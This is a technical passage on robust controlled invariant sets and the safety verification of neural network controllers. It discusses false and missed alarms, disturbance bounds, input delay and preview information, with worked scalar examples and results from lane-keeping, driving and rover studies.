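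Controller A's worst next state from 2.3 is 2.57, which lies between the two bounds, so after 20 rounds it is still unclear whether the alarm is false. The outside-in iteration resolves this at round 24, when its half-width falls just below 2.57. For neural plant models without disturbances, the method of Ye and colleagues provides both bounds, but it leaves the question unresolved for states in its undecided boxes.

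### The system never reaches the flagged state

Let *controller B* be the earlier network that returns −0.5x for |x| up to 2 and zero beyond. On |x| ≤ 2.5, the test flags every state with |x| above 2, which is 20% of the set. These alarms are all false for a system that starts within ±2, because it never reaches the flagged states, but they are true for a system that may start at 2.2.

Software engineers have the same difficulty with *k-induction*, a method for proving that a program never violates a property. The base case shows that the property holds for the first k steps. The step case shows that if the property holds for k steps in a row, it also holds at the next. *Beyond k-induction* (2019) explains that the step case yields spurious counterexamples because it considers all sequences of k steps, including many that the program can never produce. The invariant-set test resembles a step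 case with k = 1.

*Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking [Extended]* (2021) describes how to check whether a counterexample is spurious. The user tries to prove by k-induction that the system never visits the suspicious state. If the base case and step case both hold, the counterexample is spurious, so the user excludes the state and repeats the original check. If only the step case fails, the result is inconclusive, and the method treats the counterexample as valid but records it for later.

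For controller B at x = 2.3, this check would remain inconclusive however large k is. The network returns zero beyond 2, so a disturbance of −0.41 can hold the state at 2.05 for any number of steps before a disturbance of −0.16 moves it to 2.3. The step case can't rule out this sequence, although no real run reaches 2.05. Proving that |x| never exceeds 2 takes only k = 1, so excluding a whole region can be easier than excluding a single state. The practical remedy is to repeat the test on |x| ≤ 2.

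### The dangerous disturbance never occurs

*Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018), an older study of classical controllers, shows how strongly a verdict can depend on the disturbance. The study looked for failures that a better controller could have avoided. The researchers computed a controlled invariant set and started simulated runs on its boundary, where safety is still possible but few inputs will maintain it. To find boundary points, they fixed all state variables but one and followed the other to the ends of each polytope, discarding ends that lay inside another polytope.

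The dual game supplied the hostile disturbances. Where it gave no winning disturbance, a simple rule could push the state outwards as far as possible at each step. The region where the game gives a winning disturbance was computed conservatively, so some states could lie between that region and the invariant set. For those states, the computed sets did not show whether a violation was avoidable.

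In the cruise-control task, the car had to stay at least 4 metres and 1.7 seconds behind the car ahead, which could brake at up to 0.97 m/s² and accelerate at up to 0.65 m/s². The table gives the percentage of runs from the boundary that violated the specification. Comma AI is an open-source driving package.

| Controller | No generated disturbance | Dual game | Car ahead brakes fully | Car ahead settles at the desired speed |
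|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 600 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 41 |
| Proportional, gain 4,000 | 16 | 100 | 100 | 12 |
| MPC, 2-step plan | 28 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| MPC, 8-step plan | 14 | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Comma AI | 44 | 48 | 48 | 56 |

When the car ahead settles at the desired speed, the high-gain proportional controller looks about as safe as the MPC with an eight-step plan. Under the dual game, the proportional controller fails in every run and the MPC fails in 15%. The change is even larger in lane keeping, where an MPC with a two-step plan never fails without generated disturbances and always fails with them.

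Whether an alarm is false also depends on the choice of requirement. Under the dual game, the high-gain controller always broke some part of the specification but collided in only 8% of runs. Comma AI never collided in the cruise-control tests, although it often followed too closely.

The dual game doesn't always find the worst disturbance from these starting states. Full braking made the eight-step MPC fail in 23% of runs, more often than the dual game did. Starting on the boundary of the set isn't always hardest either. With no generated disturbance, one proportional-integral controller failed in 42% of runs that started inside the set and 31% of runs that started on its boundary. Chou and colleagues explain that a slow car ahead can push the system out of the set over a longer time, wherever it starts.

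S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for failures at random without knowing the invariant set, found a failure of Comma AI's cruise control in 68% of its searches. The failure started inside the invariant set in only 51% of all searches. In the other 17%, it started outside the set and may have been unavoidable for any controller, so it is weak evidence against this one.

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, made a similar comparison for two neural networks that drive a car on a single-lane highway. They first proved which actions are safe in which states. A verifier then listed all the regions where each network breaks these rules, with one representative state for each region. They ran simulations from these states to see whether a crash followed, first with ordinary traffic and then with a car ahead that makes an emergency stop.

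| Network | Counterexample regions | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Crashes, emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14,917 | 538 | 3,593 |
| Second | 11,059 | 4,852 | 8,713 |

With one run per region, the simulations reproduced 4% of the first network's counterexamples in ordinary traffic and 24% with the emergency stop. For the second network, they reproduced 44% and 79%. The first network had little chance to learn how to respond to hard braking, because the car ahead rarely brakes hard in the simulator's ordinary traffic. Prebet and colleagues trained the second network with frequent emergency stops. It did not crash in 1,000 test runs with a braking car ahead, but the verifier still found thousands of states from which it crashed.

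The remaining counterexamples are not necessarily false alarms, because an emergency stop is only one possible disturbance and the simulator differs from the model used in the proof. In 181 of the second network's runs in ordinary traffic, and 40 with the emergency stop, the car would have crashed even under full braking, which the proof rules out. The simulator's coarse time steps caused these full-braking crashes, which disappeared with finer steps. In almost all of these runs, however, the car still crashed under the network's control.

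A small change in the disturbance bound can change whether a controller is judged safe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway using position estimates from camera images. When the bounds on estimation error covered 99.68% of the errors in a test set, the analysis proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds. When they covered 99.7%, it found the same controller unsafe from the same starting state. Whether an alarm at the wider bound is false depends on a few rare errors, and on whether they can occur in the most harmful order.

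### The verifier overestimates the network's outputs

If a verifier's bounds are too loose, it may return "unknown" even for a network that would pass an exact test. A user who counts "unknown" as a failure then gets a false alarm. When the verifier reports a particular state, the user can check whether the bad output is real by running the network on that state.

Splitting a proof into parts creates a similar problem. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses an intermediate condition on the network's outputs. One part of the proof shows that the network meets the condition, and the other shows that any output meeting it keeps the system in the candidate set. If either part fails, the set may still be invariant, because the condition may have been the wrong choice.

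To confirm that the set is not invariant, the method looks for a group of states in the set and a condition that all the network's outputs there satisfy, such that every output satisfying the condition leads out of the set. For controller A and |x| ≤ 2.5, the states from 2.3 to 2.4 are such a group. The outputs there all lie between −0.75 and −0.65, and with any output in that range, a disturbance of +0.5 takes the state to at least 2.51.

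Overestimates grow when a program follows a system over many steps. Lin and colleagues compared two ways of finding the states from which a rover with imperfect position estimates might hit an obstacle. The verification tool NNV follows sets of states through time and encloses them in a box at every step. Their own method bounds the network's outputs at each state and then solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds. States outside the smaller set are safe over that horizon, apart from any grid error, so at least 68% of the volume that NNV marked unsafe at 2.5 seconds was safe.

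Refinement removes such alarms but takes time. *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2025) describes a method that refines its bounds only where they conflict with a safety constraint. For a ground robot with three state variables, this method proved safety in 9.3 seconds. Dividing up the starting states also proved safety but took 540 seconds. A method that refined on a fixed schedule took 9.7 seconds and failed to prove safety. For a quadrotor with six state variables, only the targeted method succeeded, in 32 seconds.

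### Counting false and missed alarms

Four measures make it possible to compare alarm systems, provided that each figure comes with the invariant set, the starting states and the disturbance model behind it:

- The *share of the set flagged* is the volume of states with inadmissible outputs, divided by the volume of the set.
- The *share of counterexamples reproduced* is the fraction that lead to a violation in simulation.
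- *Needless interventions per hour* are the corrections a safety filter makes although the network alone would have stayed safe under the disturbances that occurred.
- *Missed violations* are the unsafe states or runs that raise no alarm.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls the share flagged the *violation rate* and gives an exact way to compute it. A program keeps halving the region of network inputs until each piece either satisfies or violates the property everywhere, then adds up the violating pieces. The result is the probability that a uniformly random input violates the property. But a running system doesn't visit its states uniformly, so the violation rate is a poor guide to danger. Controller A has a rate of 11% and is unsafe from every starting state if disturbances can reach 0.5, while Controller B has a rate of 20% and is safe from every start within ±2.

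The share of alarms that simulation reproduces depends on how long the simulation runs. Controller A takes fifteen steps to get from 2.3 past the safety limit, so a ten-step run would make a true alarm look false. The share also depends on how the verifier divides up the unsafe states, because it may cover the same volume with one large region or a thousand tiny ones.

An engineer can count needless interventions by replaying each one from the logged state, with the network in control and the recorded disturbances. This works for wind or road curvature. It is less reliable for traffic, because another driver might have reacted differently if the filter had not intervened. If a filter checks ten outputs a second, needlessly correcting just one in 10,000 adds up to 3.6 needless interventions an hour.

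Missed violations are harder to count, because a search can fail to find a violation that exists. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with random estimation errors from each state on a grid. The results settled after 1,000 runs per state, but the simulations still missed many unsafe states. Lin and colleagues identified the missed states by comparing the results with the exact worst case, which they had computed for that controller.

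In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) found a way to limit missed violations when training a network that represents a safe set. The usual search follows gradients from a few starting points and explores only the areas near them. They instead used an ensemble of decision trees to find regions that together cover a chosen share of the violating volume, such as 95%, with a stated level of confidence. This shortened certification on every benchmark they tried. Counting the violations exactly is generally impractical because the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

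Imperfect sensors can also cause the invariant-set test to miss violations. In a small example by Yang and Ozay, two states need opposite inputs, but the controller cannot always tell them apart. Both states belong to the maximal controlled invariant set for a controller with perfect information, but with imperfect observations, every controller can fail from at least one of them. A network that chooses the correct input whenever it receives the exact state would pass the test and could still fail in use.

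### What a false alarm costs

During development, a false alarm matters little if a program can dismiss it with little computation. Clement and colleagues check every sampled state exactly before training on it, so a region that includes harmless states only makes the sampling less efficient. Missing a region is worse, because the formal verifier then starts too early, finds the violation that the search missed, and sends the network back for more training.

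An exact check of the network's output can't show that an alarm is false when the alarm comes from an unrealistic disturbance or an unreachable state. If an engineer retrains on such alarms, the network learns to avoid harmless behaviour. Suppose disturbances never exceed 0.2, but an engineer retrains controller A to pass the test for 0.5. At x = 2.5 the controller must return −1 instead of −0.75, and this stronger correction makes the system no safer. Rober describes a related problem. A network trained to imitate an MPC may run very close to a constraint, which makes its safety hard to prove, but widening the constraint to make the proof easier can worsen the controller's performance.

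During operation, the harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does in place of the controller's action. Lin and colleagues, in a second study, considered a lunar rover that can drive in the dark, but whose position error grows until it turns on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. They computed how long the rover could safely wait before turning them on. The resulting schedule turned the lights on slightly earlier for a neural controller than for the MPC it imitated. Part of the difference comes from the network's real errors, and part from loose bounds on its outputs, which waste energy without making the rover safer.

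A needless correction to a car's driving can itself be dangerous. In Prebet and colleagues' model, the fallback is to brake when the other car is ahead and to accelerate when it is behind, so braking needlessly for a car ahead can reduce the gap to a car behind. Their simulations show why engineers may still accept some needless corrections. When the car ahead made an emergency stop, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a filter and in none with one. A filter that chose the network's preferred action among the safe ones also matched the best driving scores in those runs and in ordinary traffic.

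## Why is even the largest robust set too cautious?

The maximal robust set is the least cautious set that keeps the guarantee against every disturbance in D. It can still be too cautious because the engineer specified D, and the system may never meet most of the disturbances D allows. For example, the set raises an alarm about controller A at x = 2.3 that is false if disturbances never exceed one third.

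Liu distinguishes the caution added by the computation method from the caution inherent in the system. According to Liu, most research has tried to approximate the maximal set more closely, which reduces only the first kind. To enlarge the maximal set itself, an engineer has to change the problem, for example by using a stronger actuator or assuming a smaller disturbance set. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that a robust controlled invariant set remains one when the set of allowed inputs grows or the disturbance set shrinks.

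### What the worst case lets a disturbance do

The condition |d| ≤ 0.5 limits only the size of the disturbance, so the guarantee has to cover several kinds of behavior that a real disturbance may never show.

The largest robust set must allow for every possible disturbance sequence, including one that stays at its extreme forever. This fixes the edge of the set at 2.5, where the strongest input just balances the state's growth plus a constant disturbance of +0.5. Suppose instead that a gust of +0.5 lasts at most five steps and is followed by a long calm. A controller can then recover from any state up to about 3.5, because the strongest correction keeps the state below 5 until the gust ends and can then bring it back.

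The ordinary condition also allows the disturbance to jump from any value to any other. Suppose it can really change by at most 0.1 per step. The controller can work out the latest disturbance from the last two states and its own last input. If that disturbance was −0.5, the next is at most −0.4, and reaching +0.5 takes ten steps. In that time the controller can bring the system back from as far out as 4.98, whereas the ordinary condition rejects every state beyond 2.5, whatever the last disturbance was. *Less Conservative Robust Reference Governors and Their Applications* (Castroviejo-Fernandez, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about reference governors, which are supervisors that adjust the target given to an already stable system. If a disturbance has a wide range but changes slowly, a governor that doesn't account for the limit on its rate of change can be needlessly restrictive.

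A third assumption is that the controller chooses its input from the state alone, and the disturbance then takes the value that does the most harm against that input. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes such disturbances as optimally adversarial. Wind and road bends don't react to steering, but a controller that can't detect them in advance has to allow for them in either direction.

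Finally, Liu notes that most work on safety control uses the same disturbance set at every state. Suppose the disturbance reaches 0.5 only for |x| below 1 and stays within 0.2 elsewhere. The maximal set is then |x| ≤ 4, but applying the larger bound everywhere shrinks it to |x| ≤ 2.5. A related loss occurs when a controller is designed from recorded data. One unknown sequence of disturbances affected the recording, so the controllers in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning* (2026) guard against every sequence within the disturbance bound, and their performance falls as the bound grows.

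### How the set shrinks and then disappears

Let the disturbance bound in the scalar system be c instead of 0.5. An invariant interval |x| ≤ h has to meet two conditions:

- At the edge, the strongest input must hold the state against the worst disturbance, so 1.2h − 1 + c ≤ h, which gives h ≤ 5(1 − c).
- The disturbance alone spreads the next state over a width of 2c, and the interval must be at least that wide, so h ≥ c.

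Both conditions can hold only if c ≤ 5(1 − c), which means c ≤ 5/6, or about 0.83. For these values of c, the maximal half-width is 5(1 − c), and an input u is admissible when |u| ≤ 1 and |1.2x + u| ≤ 5 − 6c.

| Disturbance bound c | Half-width | Admissible inputs at x = 0 | Admissible inputs at x = 1 | Share of the set flagged for controller A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0% |
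| 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.8 to 0.8 | −1 to −0.4 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −1 only | 78% |
| 0.9 | no set | none | none | – |

Controller A is the same network in every row. The share of states at which it is flagged starts to rise once the bound c passes 1/3, and at c = 5/6 it is flagged at every state except x = 0. The robust set still extends 0.83 to either side of zero at that bound, but each state has only one admissible input, −1.2x, so a network would pass only if it computed exactly this function. If c is slightly larger, no robust set exists.

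This sudden end comes from the timing assumption. If the controller knew the current disturbance before acting, the second condition would not apply, and the half-width would shrink steadily to zero at c = 1, where the disturbance is as strong as the input.

*On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (Trodden, Maestre and Ishii, 2025) derives formulas for disturbance sizes at which no robust set can exist in a linear system. For the scalar system, the condition approaches c > 1/1.2 as the number of steps grows. This is the same threshold of 5/6, the input limit divided by the growth factor. It does not depend on the safety limit of 8, so when c exceeds this threshold, no robust set would exist even if the specification were relaxed to |x| ≤ 80.

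They find that for unstable systems the critical disturbance size depends mostly on how fast the system grows. For stable systems, the shape and size of the constraints matter more. Take the earlier stable system, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) + d(t), with |u| ≤ 0.5 and |x| ≤ 8. The whole safe interval is invariant for disturbances up to 4.5, and for larger disturbances, no part of it is. Widening the safe interval to |x| ≤ 10 raises this threshold to 5.5.

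If any round of the outside-in iteration returns the empty set, this proves that the safe states contain no robust controlled invariant set, as Trodden and colleagues recall. In the original scalar system with c = 0.9, the set becomes empty at round 18, which is also the number of steps the worst disturbance needs to drive the state from 0 past 8 against the best controller.

### Errors that engineers count as disturbance

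Engineers often add model error and sensing error to the disturbance bound. *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) uses a single margin for outside disturbances, modelling errors and computation errors. The paper shows that the maximal set computed without disturbances has no margin, so some margin is necessary. But adding the errors together can shrink the set more than the errors themselves require.

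If a sensor misreads the state of the scalar system by up to 0.05, *Output Feedback Design for Parameter Varying Systems subject to Persistent Disturbances* (2025) combines the disturbance with the measurement noise at the present and the next step. Here that gives a total bound of 0.5 + 1.2 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.61, and the half-width for the measured state falls to 1.95. The sum counts the sensor's error at each step twice, once when the measurement arrives and again when the controller uses it, as if these were separate errors. In fact, a controller that starts with the true state within ±2.5 can keep it there by choosing an input that works for every state consistent with the measurement. At a reading of 2, the input must be −0.46 or lower instead of −0.4 or lower, so the sensing error rules out some admissible inputs without shrinking the set.

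Model error can have a larger effect. If the growth factor may lie anywhere between 1.15 and 1.25, the prediction can be wrong by 0.05|x|, which is 0.4 at the safety limit. If the engineer adds 0.4 to the disturbance bound everywhere, the total is 0.9 and no robust set exists. If the engineer instead treats the error as proportional to the state, the set has a half-width of 0.5/0.25 = 2.

Each step of input delay multiplies the effective disturbance bound by the growth factor. In the scalar system, three steps of delay raise the bound to 0.864, just above the threshold of 5/6, so no robust set exists. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Liu, Yang and Ozay, 2020) computes sets for a similar system with growth factor 1.5, inputs up to 20 and disturbances up to 2. The threshold for that system is 20/1.5, or about 13.3. The effective bound is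 10.1 after four steps of delay and 15.2 after five. This agrees with the paper's result that, with a five-step delay, a set exists only if the controller can measure the current disturbance.

### Lane keeping on real bends

The lane-keeping model of Liu and colleagues, which has four states, shows the same effects. The car travels at 30 metres per second, and the disturbance is the rate, in radians per second, at which it must turn to follow the road. The radius of the sharpest bend is the speed divided by the highest turning rate. The table gives the volume of each computed set as a percentage of the maximal set when the controller can't measure the bend in advance.

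| Disturbance bound | Sharpest bend (radius) | Finite-state machine | Fixed plan | Simple polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3,000 m | 100 | 99.8 | 0 |
| 0.015 | 2,000 m | 100 | 87.6 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 1,000 m | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 600 m | 99.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 430 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the zeros come from the method used to compute the set. At 0.03 and 0.05, the finite-state machine finds practically the whole maximal set, so a suitable controller can handle those bends. A supervisor using either of the other methods would have no guarantee on those bends. The simple polytope fails even at 0.01, where its optimisation problem has no solution.

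The zero at 0.07 doesn't prove that the maximal set is empty, because the finite-state machine gives only an inner approximation. In Liu's other four-state test, the approximate set became empty before the maximal one did. For the car, this uncertainty may not matter much. In Michigan's road design manual, the largest value at this speed is 0.05, so a designer who used 0.07 for extra caution would be preparing for bends that the manual doesn't allow.

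Delay can make even the maximal set empty. For the same car, with the bound of 0.05 and a steering delay of ten steps (one second), Liu and colleagues found no robust set unless the controller knew the road at least eight steps ahead. A better algorithm would not help, because there is no set to find. They also simulated a supervisor whose set ignored both the delay and the preview. The road followed a gentle sine wave, which is far from the worst case, but the car still left the safe region after 4.9 seconds. A supervisor whose set accounted for both kept the car safe throughout.

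### Is the caution worth accepting?

That simulation supports the usual argument for worst-case bounds, which is that leaving something out of the model can cause real failures. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) explains that a tighter bound gives a larger safe set and leaves a learning controller more freedom, but a bound that misses part of the real disturbance can permit actions that violate the constraints.

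Data are a weak basis for tightening a bound because the disturbances that cause accidents are rare. If 10,000 recorded drives contain no emergency stop, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet that makes a million drives a day would have about 300 emergency stops daily. Prebet and colleagues' first driving network crashed because its training data had the same gap.

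A worst-case bound also needs no probability model. Liu considers probabilistic invariant sets appropriate when the statistics of the disturbance are known, but they are harder to compute, and the statistics are easy to get wrong. For example, once controller A has let the state reach 2.57, fourteen more disturbances of +0.5 take it past 8. If each disturbance were independently +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, the chance of fourteen in a row at +0.5 would be 1 in 16,384. But on a long bend, the bend causes all fourteen, so their probability is close to that of meeting the bend.

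Some disturbances really are adversarial. Trodden and colleagues consider an attacker who injects false data into the control signal and waits for the right moment to begin. If the attacker's disturbances are large enough that no robust set exists, the operator can't keep the system safe even after detecting the attack.

These arguments are strongest when the bound describes something that can happen. A road can hold its sharpest bend long enough to matter. Under a persistent extreme, the scalar system takes 22 steps to fail from x = 2.6, or 2.2 seconds at the car's rate of ten steps a second, and many bends last longer. The disturbance can't jump between extremes, because the road would have to change from its sharpest left bend to its sharpest right bend within three metres. But ruling out such jumps would not move the edge of the scalar set when the disturbance is already at +0.5, because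 the persistent extreme determines that edge. Much of the shrinkage in lane keeping is therefore probably justified. Shrinkage is harder to justify for the airship that Teuber and colleagues studied, whose collisions required particular sequences of gusts.

*Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem* (2018) notes that an excessive disturbance bound shrinks both the safe region and the region where the system can learn. A controller confined this way may never collect the data that would justify a smaller bound. Castroviejo-Fernandez and colleagues warn that a disturbance set large enough to cover the extremes seen in experiments may leave few or no safe commands.

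In the scalar system, if the engineer raises the bound from 0.8 to include a single logged disturbance of 0.85, the robust set disappears and the guarantee against ordinary, everyday disturbances is lost. If the bound stays at 0.8, the set is |x| ≤ 1. A disturbance of 0.85 can then take the state no further than 1.05, and the strongest correction brings it back into the set at the next step if the following disturbance is at most 0.74.

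## How far does knowing the coming disturbance reduce false alarms?

A robust set allows for every possible bend in the road, even when a camera on the car shows that the next stretch is straight. Engineers can remove some of this caution without narrowing the disturbance set if they give the controller or its supervisor a preview of the next few disturbance values. A camera or a map provides the road curvature, a laser scanner measures the wind about to reach a turbine, and a path planner provides the trajectory a vehicle will have to follow. The controller or supervisor then has to assume the worst case only for disturbances beyond the preview.

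### Adding the coming disturbances to the state

With p-step preview, the controller knows the state x(t) and the disturbances d(t) to d(t+p−1) when it chooses u(t). One-step preview therefore means measuring the current disturbance before acting. Liu and Ozay turn this into an ordinary invariant-set problem by attaching the known disturbances d₁, …, d_p to the state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d₁(t))

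d₁(t+1) = d₂(t), d₂(t+1) = d₃(t), and so on

d_p(t+1) = the disturbance that has just come into view.

The list of known disturbances moves up by one place each step, and only the new entry at its end is unknown. The earlier definitions also apply to this augmented system. Let C_p be its maximal robust set. Each member of C_p pairs a state with a preview, so the same position in the lane can be safe before a straight stretch of road and unsafe before a bend.

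Computing C_p can be expensive, but Liu and Ozay enclose it between two sets that cost less. For any shorter preview q,

C_q × D^(p−q) ⊆ C_p ⊆ C_co × D^p.

The left-hand side holds because a controller can ignore the extra information, so whatever is safe with q steps of preview stays safe with p steps, whichever values the additional disturbances take. On the right, C_co is the maximal set for an imaginary system in which the controller chooses the disturbance as well as the input. From a state outside C_co, the controller can't keep the system safe even by choosing every disturbance, so no amount of preview can make that state safe. Liu and Ozay suggest comparing the volumes of the two bounds before computing a longer preview, since the gap limits what the extra steps could gain.

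The gap can be misleading, though, because it can be large even when more preview would not help. Take the system x(t+1) = u(t) + d(t) with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 1 and |d| ≤ 5. A cooperative disturbance would keep every safe state safe, so the outer bound contains the whole safe interval. But C_p is empty for every p, because a disturbance of 5 makes the next state at least 4 whatever the input, no matter how early the controller knows about it.

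For the scalar system, one substitution gives C_p exactly. A displacement now grows by a factor of 1.2 each step, so a disturbance at the next step has the same effect as a displacement of d₁/1.2 now, and the one after that has the effect of d₂/1.2². Add these to the state:

z = x + d₁/1.2 + d₂/1.2² + … + d_p/1.2^p.

Then z(t+1) = 1.2z(t) + u(t) + e(t), where e is the newly visible disturbance divided by 1.2^p. This is the original system again with a smaller disturbance, of at most 0.5/1.2^p. The earlier formula for the half-width, 5(1 − c), now gives

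C_p: |z| ≤ 5 − 2.5/1.2^p.

| Preview steps p | Limit on \|z\| | \|x\| safe for at least one preview | \|x\| safe for every preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.26 | 4.03 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 5.49 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.60 | 6.69 | 2.5 |
| no limit | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

(The last row gives values that longer previews approach but never reach.)

The third column grows a lot and the fourth stays the same. At x = 3, a controller with one-step preview can keep the system safe only if the coming disturbance is −0.1 or lower. Beyond 2.5, no controller can keep the system safe against a constant disturbance of +0.5. The best response is the strongest correction, which a controller without preview would apply anyway, so knowing the disturbance in advance doesn't help. Preview separates safe situations from unsafe ones that a robust set has to treat alike, but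 it doesn't make the worst-case disturbance any less harmful.

Liu and Ozay show the effect on a lane-keeping model with four states, a speed of 30 metres per second and five steps of preview. They computed the maximal set without preview, combined it with every possible five-step preview, and enlarged the result by ten rounds of the inside-out iteration. They then picked a starting state and a preview from the part that the enlargement had added, and ran the same linear controller twice from there, each time supervised by a safety filter. The supervisor that used the preview set kept the car in the lane throughout the simulation, while the one that used the ordinary robust set let it leave the lane at the second time step. The second supervisor had no safety guarantee from that starting state, which lay outside the ordinary set, but the run shows that the ordinary set excluded a state from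 which the car could be kept in the lane.

### Which alarms disappear

Whether an alarm is raised depends on the set of admissible inputs. In the scalar system with one-step preview, u is admissible when |1.2x + u + d₁| ≤ 2.5, so the next state must be within ±2.5 under the disturbance that is actually coming. At x = 2.3, controller A's output gives a next state of 2.07 + d₁. Preview removes the alarm if d₁ is at most 0.43, but not if it is 0.5.

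Two-step preview can remove even that alarm. The next state can be 2.57 if the disturbance after that is at most about 0.41, because the strongest correction then brings the state back to 2.5. With p steps of preview, the condition becomes |1.2z + u| ≤ 5 − 3/1.2^p. The table shows how often controller A violates this condition, counting all combinations of a state within ±2.5 and a preview. In the middle column, the previewed disturbances vary independently. In the last column, the disturbance is constant over the whole preview, as on a long bend.

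| Preview steps | Share flagged, independent disturbances | Share flagged, constant disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 0.76% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.39% |

One step of preview removes seven-eighths of the flagged combinations in both cases. The benefit of further steps depends heavily on how the disturbance behaves. If each value is independent of the last, a run of bad values is so rare that a few more steps remove almost every alarm. On long bends the share flagged falls much more slowly, and even unlimited preview leaves it at 0.23%. The remaining alarms are true, because these bends are so sharp and so long that controller A's output puts the car where no later action can keep it safe.

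Preview may also delay a false alarm rather than remove it. Suppose the disturbance stays at 0.3, which controller A can handle forever. Without preview, the supervisor raises a false alarm at x = 2.3. With one-step preview, it lets that output and the next two pass, but raises the alarm at the following step, at x = 2.49, because the next state would be 2.54. One-step preview covers only the current disturbance of 0.3, so the supervisor must allow for 0.5 afterwards. The false alarm still comes eventually with four steps of preview, but never with five, because the preview then always covers enough of the gentle bend ahead.

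Similarly, if a gust of +0.5 lasts five steps, a supervisor with five-step preview can't dismiss the alarm at 2.3, because the preview covers only the gust. With six-step preview it can, provided the sixth disturbance is at most 0.32. The useful length of preview therefore depends on how long disturbances last, because the supervisor has to assume that a disturbance continues indefinitely if the preview doesn't reach its end.

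These figures cover only states within ±2.5. The full preview set, C₁, also contains states farther out, where the network has to react strongly, and the test flags 4.8% of the whole set for controller A. An engineer who switches to the preview set and tests the network on all of it may get new alarms about states that the old test didn't cover. These alarms are false if the system never starts in or reaches those states.

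### Where no set exists without preview

Measuring just the current disturbance can make a guarantee possible where there would otherwise be none, because the controller can then choose its input to suit that disturbance. Liu and colleagues call such a disturbance *measurable*.

In the scalar system with disturbances up to 0.5, measuring the coming disturbance does not enlarge the set of states that are safe under every disturbance, which stays at ±2.5. With disturbances up to 0.9, no robust set exists without the measurement, but with it the set is ±0.5. The controller is strong enough to hold the state in that range, and fails without the measurement only because it must choose its input before the direction of the disturbance is known.

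Liu and Ozay give a larger example in which longer preview matters. A number moves through a chain of ten registers, one per step, picking up a disturbance of at most c at each, and it must stay within ±1 throughout. The controller chooses the number freely when it enters but can't change it afterwards. Without preview, ten unknown disturbances must fit within ±1, so c can be at most 0.1. With preview, the controller can start the number low if it sees that the disturbances will push it up. The largest tolerable c rises with the length of the preview until it reaches 2/9 at six steps, and longer preview doesn't raise it further. Nine disturbances of 2/9 add up to 2, the whole width of the permitted range, so if c is any larger, some sequences will push the number out of range even if the controller knows them completely.

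Preview helps even more when the input is delayed. Each step of delay multiplies the effective disturbance by the growth factor, and in the prediction method of Liu and colleagues, each step of preview removes one of these multiplications. With a three-step delay, the scalar system has no robust set. One step of preview brings the effective disturbance back to 0.72 and restores a robust set with a half-width of 1.4 for the predicted state.

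In the test system, which has a growth factor of 1.5, each extra step of delay requires exactly one more step of preview. A delay of 5 steps requires 1 step of preview before any set exists, 10 require 6, 15 require 11, and 20 require 16. In the lane-keeping model with a ten-step steering delay, a robust set requires eight steps of preview, or 24 metres of road. A camera can easily see that far. An engineer who left the camera out of the model would conclude that no controller can guarantee safety, and every output of every network would count as unsafe.

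### How much preview is enough

*Quantifying the Value of Preview Information for Safety Control* (Liu and Ozay, 2023) defines the *safety regret* to measure what a limited preview gives up. The regret is the distance between the set of states that are safe for at least one p-step preview and the limit of that set as p grows. For the scalar system it is 5/1.2^p, so it halves about every four steps. It is 0.81 with ten steps of preview and 0.13 with twenty.

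By their main theorem, the regret for linear systems shrinks at least exponentially as the preview gets longer. The theorem requires convex, bounded constraints, a resting point in their interior, and a system that the input and a cooperative disturbance could together bring to rest. The proof starts with a set that is safe with a short preview and finds the states that could reach it in one step if the disturbance cooperated. Each of these states is safe for at least one preview that is a step longer. In the scalar system, the input and disturbance can together reach 1.5, so the set grows from ±2.5 to ±(2.5 + 1.5)/1.2 = ±3.33 and then to ±4.03, as in the first table.

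This step never involves the augmented state, so it gives a fairly quick way to find out when more preview stops enlarging the set. Liu and Ozay repeat it until the result equals C_co:

- For lane keeping with road curvature as the disturbance and no delay, the set stops growing at seven steps. If each step is a tenth of a second, as in their work on delays, this is 21 metres of road.
- For a two-legged robot that must keep its balance while following a planned sequence of footsteps, it stops at ten steps.
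- For a wind turbine that adjusts the pitch of its blades, the set of states from which a predictive controller has a feasible plan stops growing at four steps.

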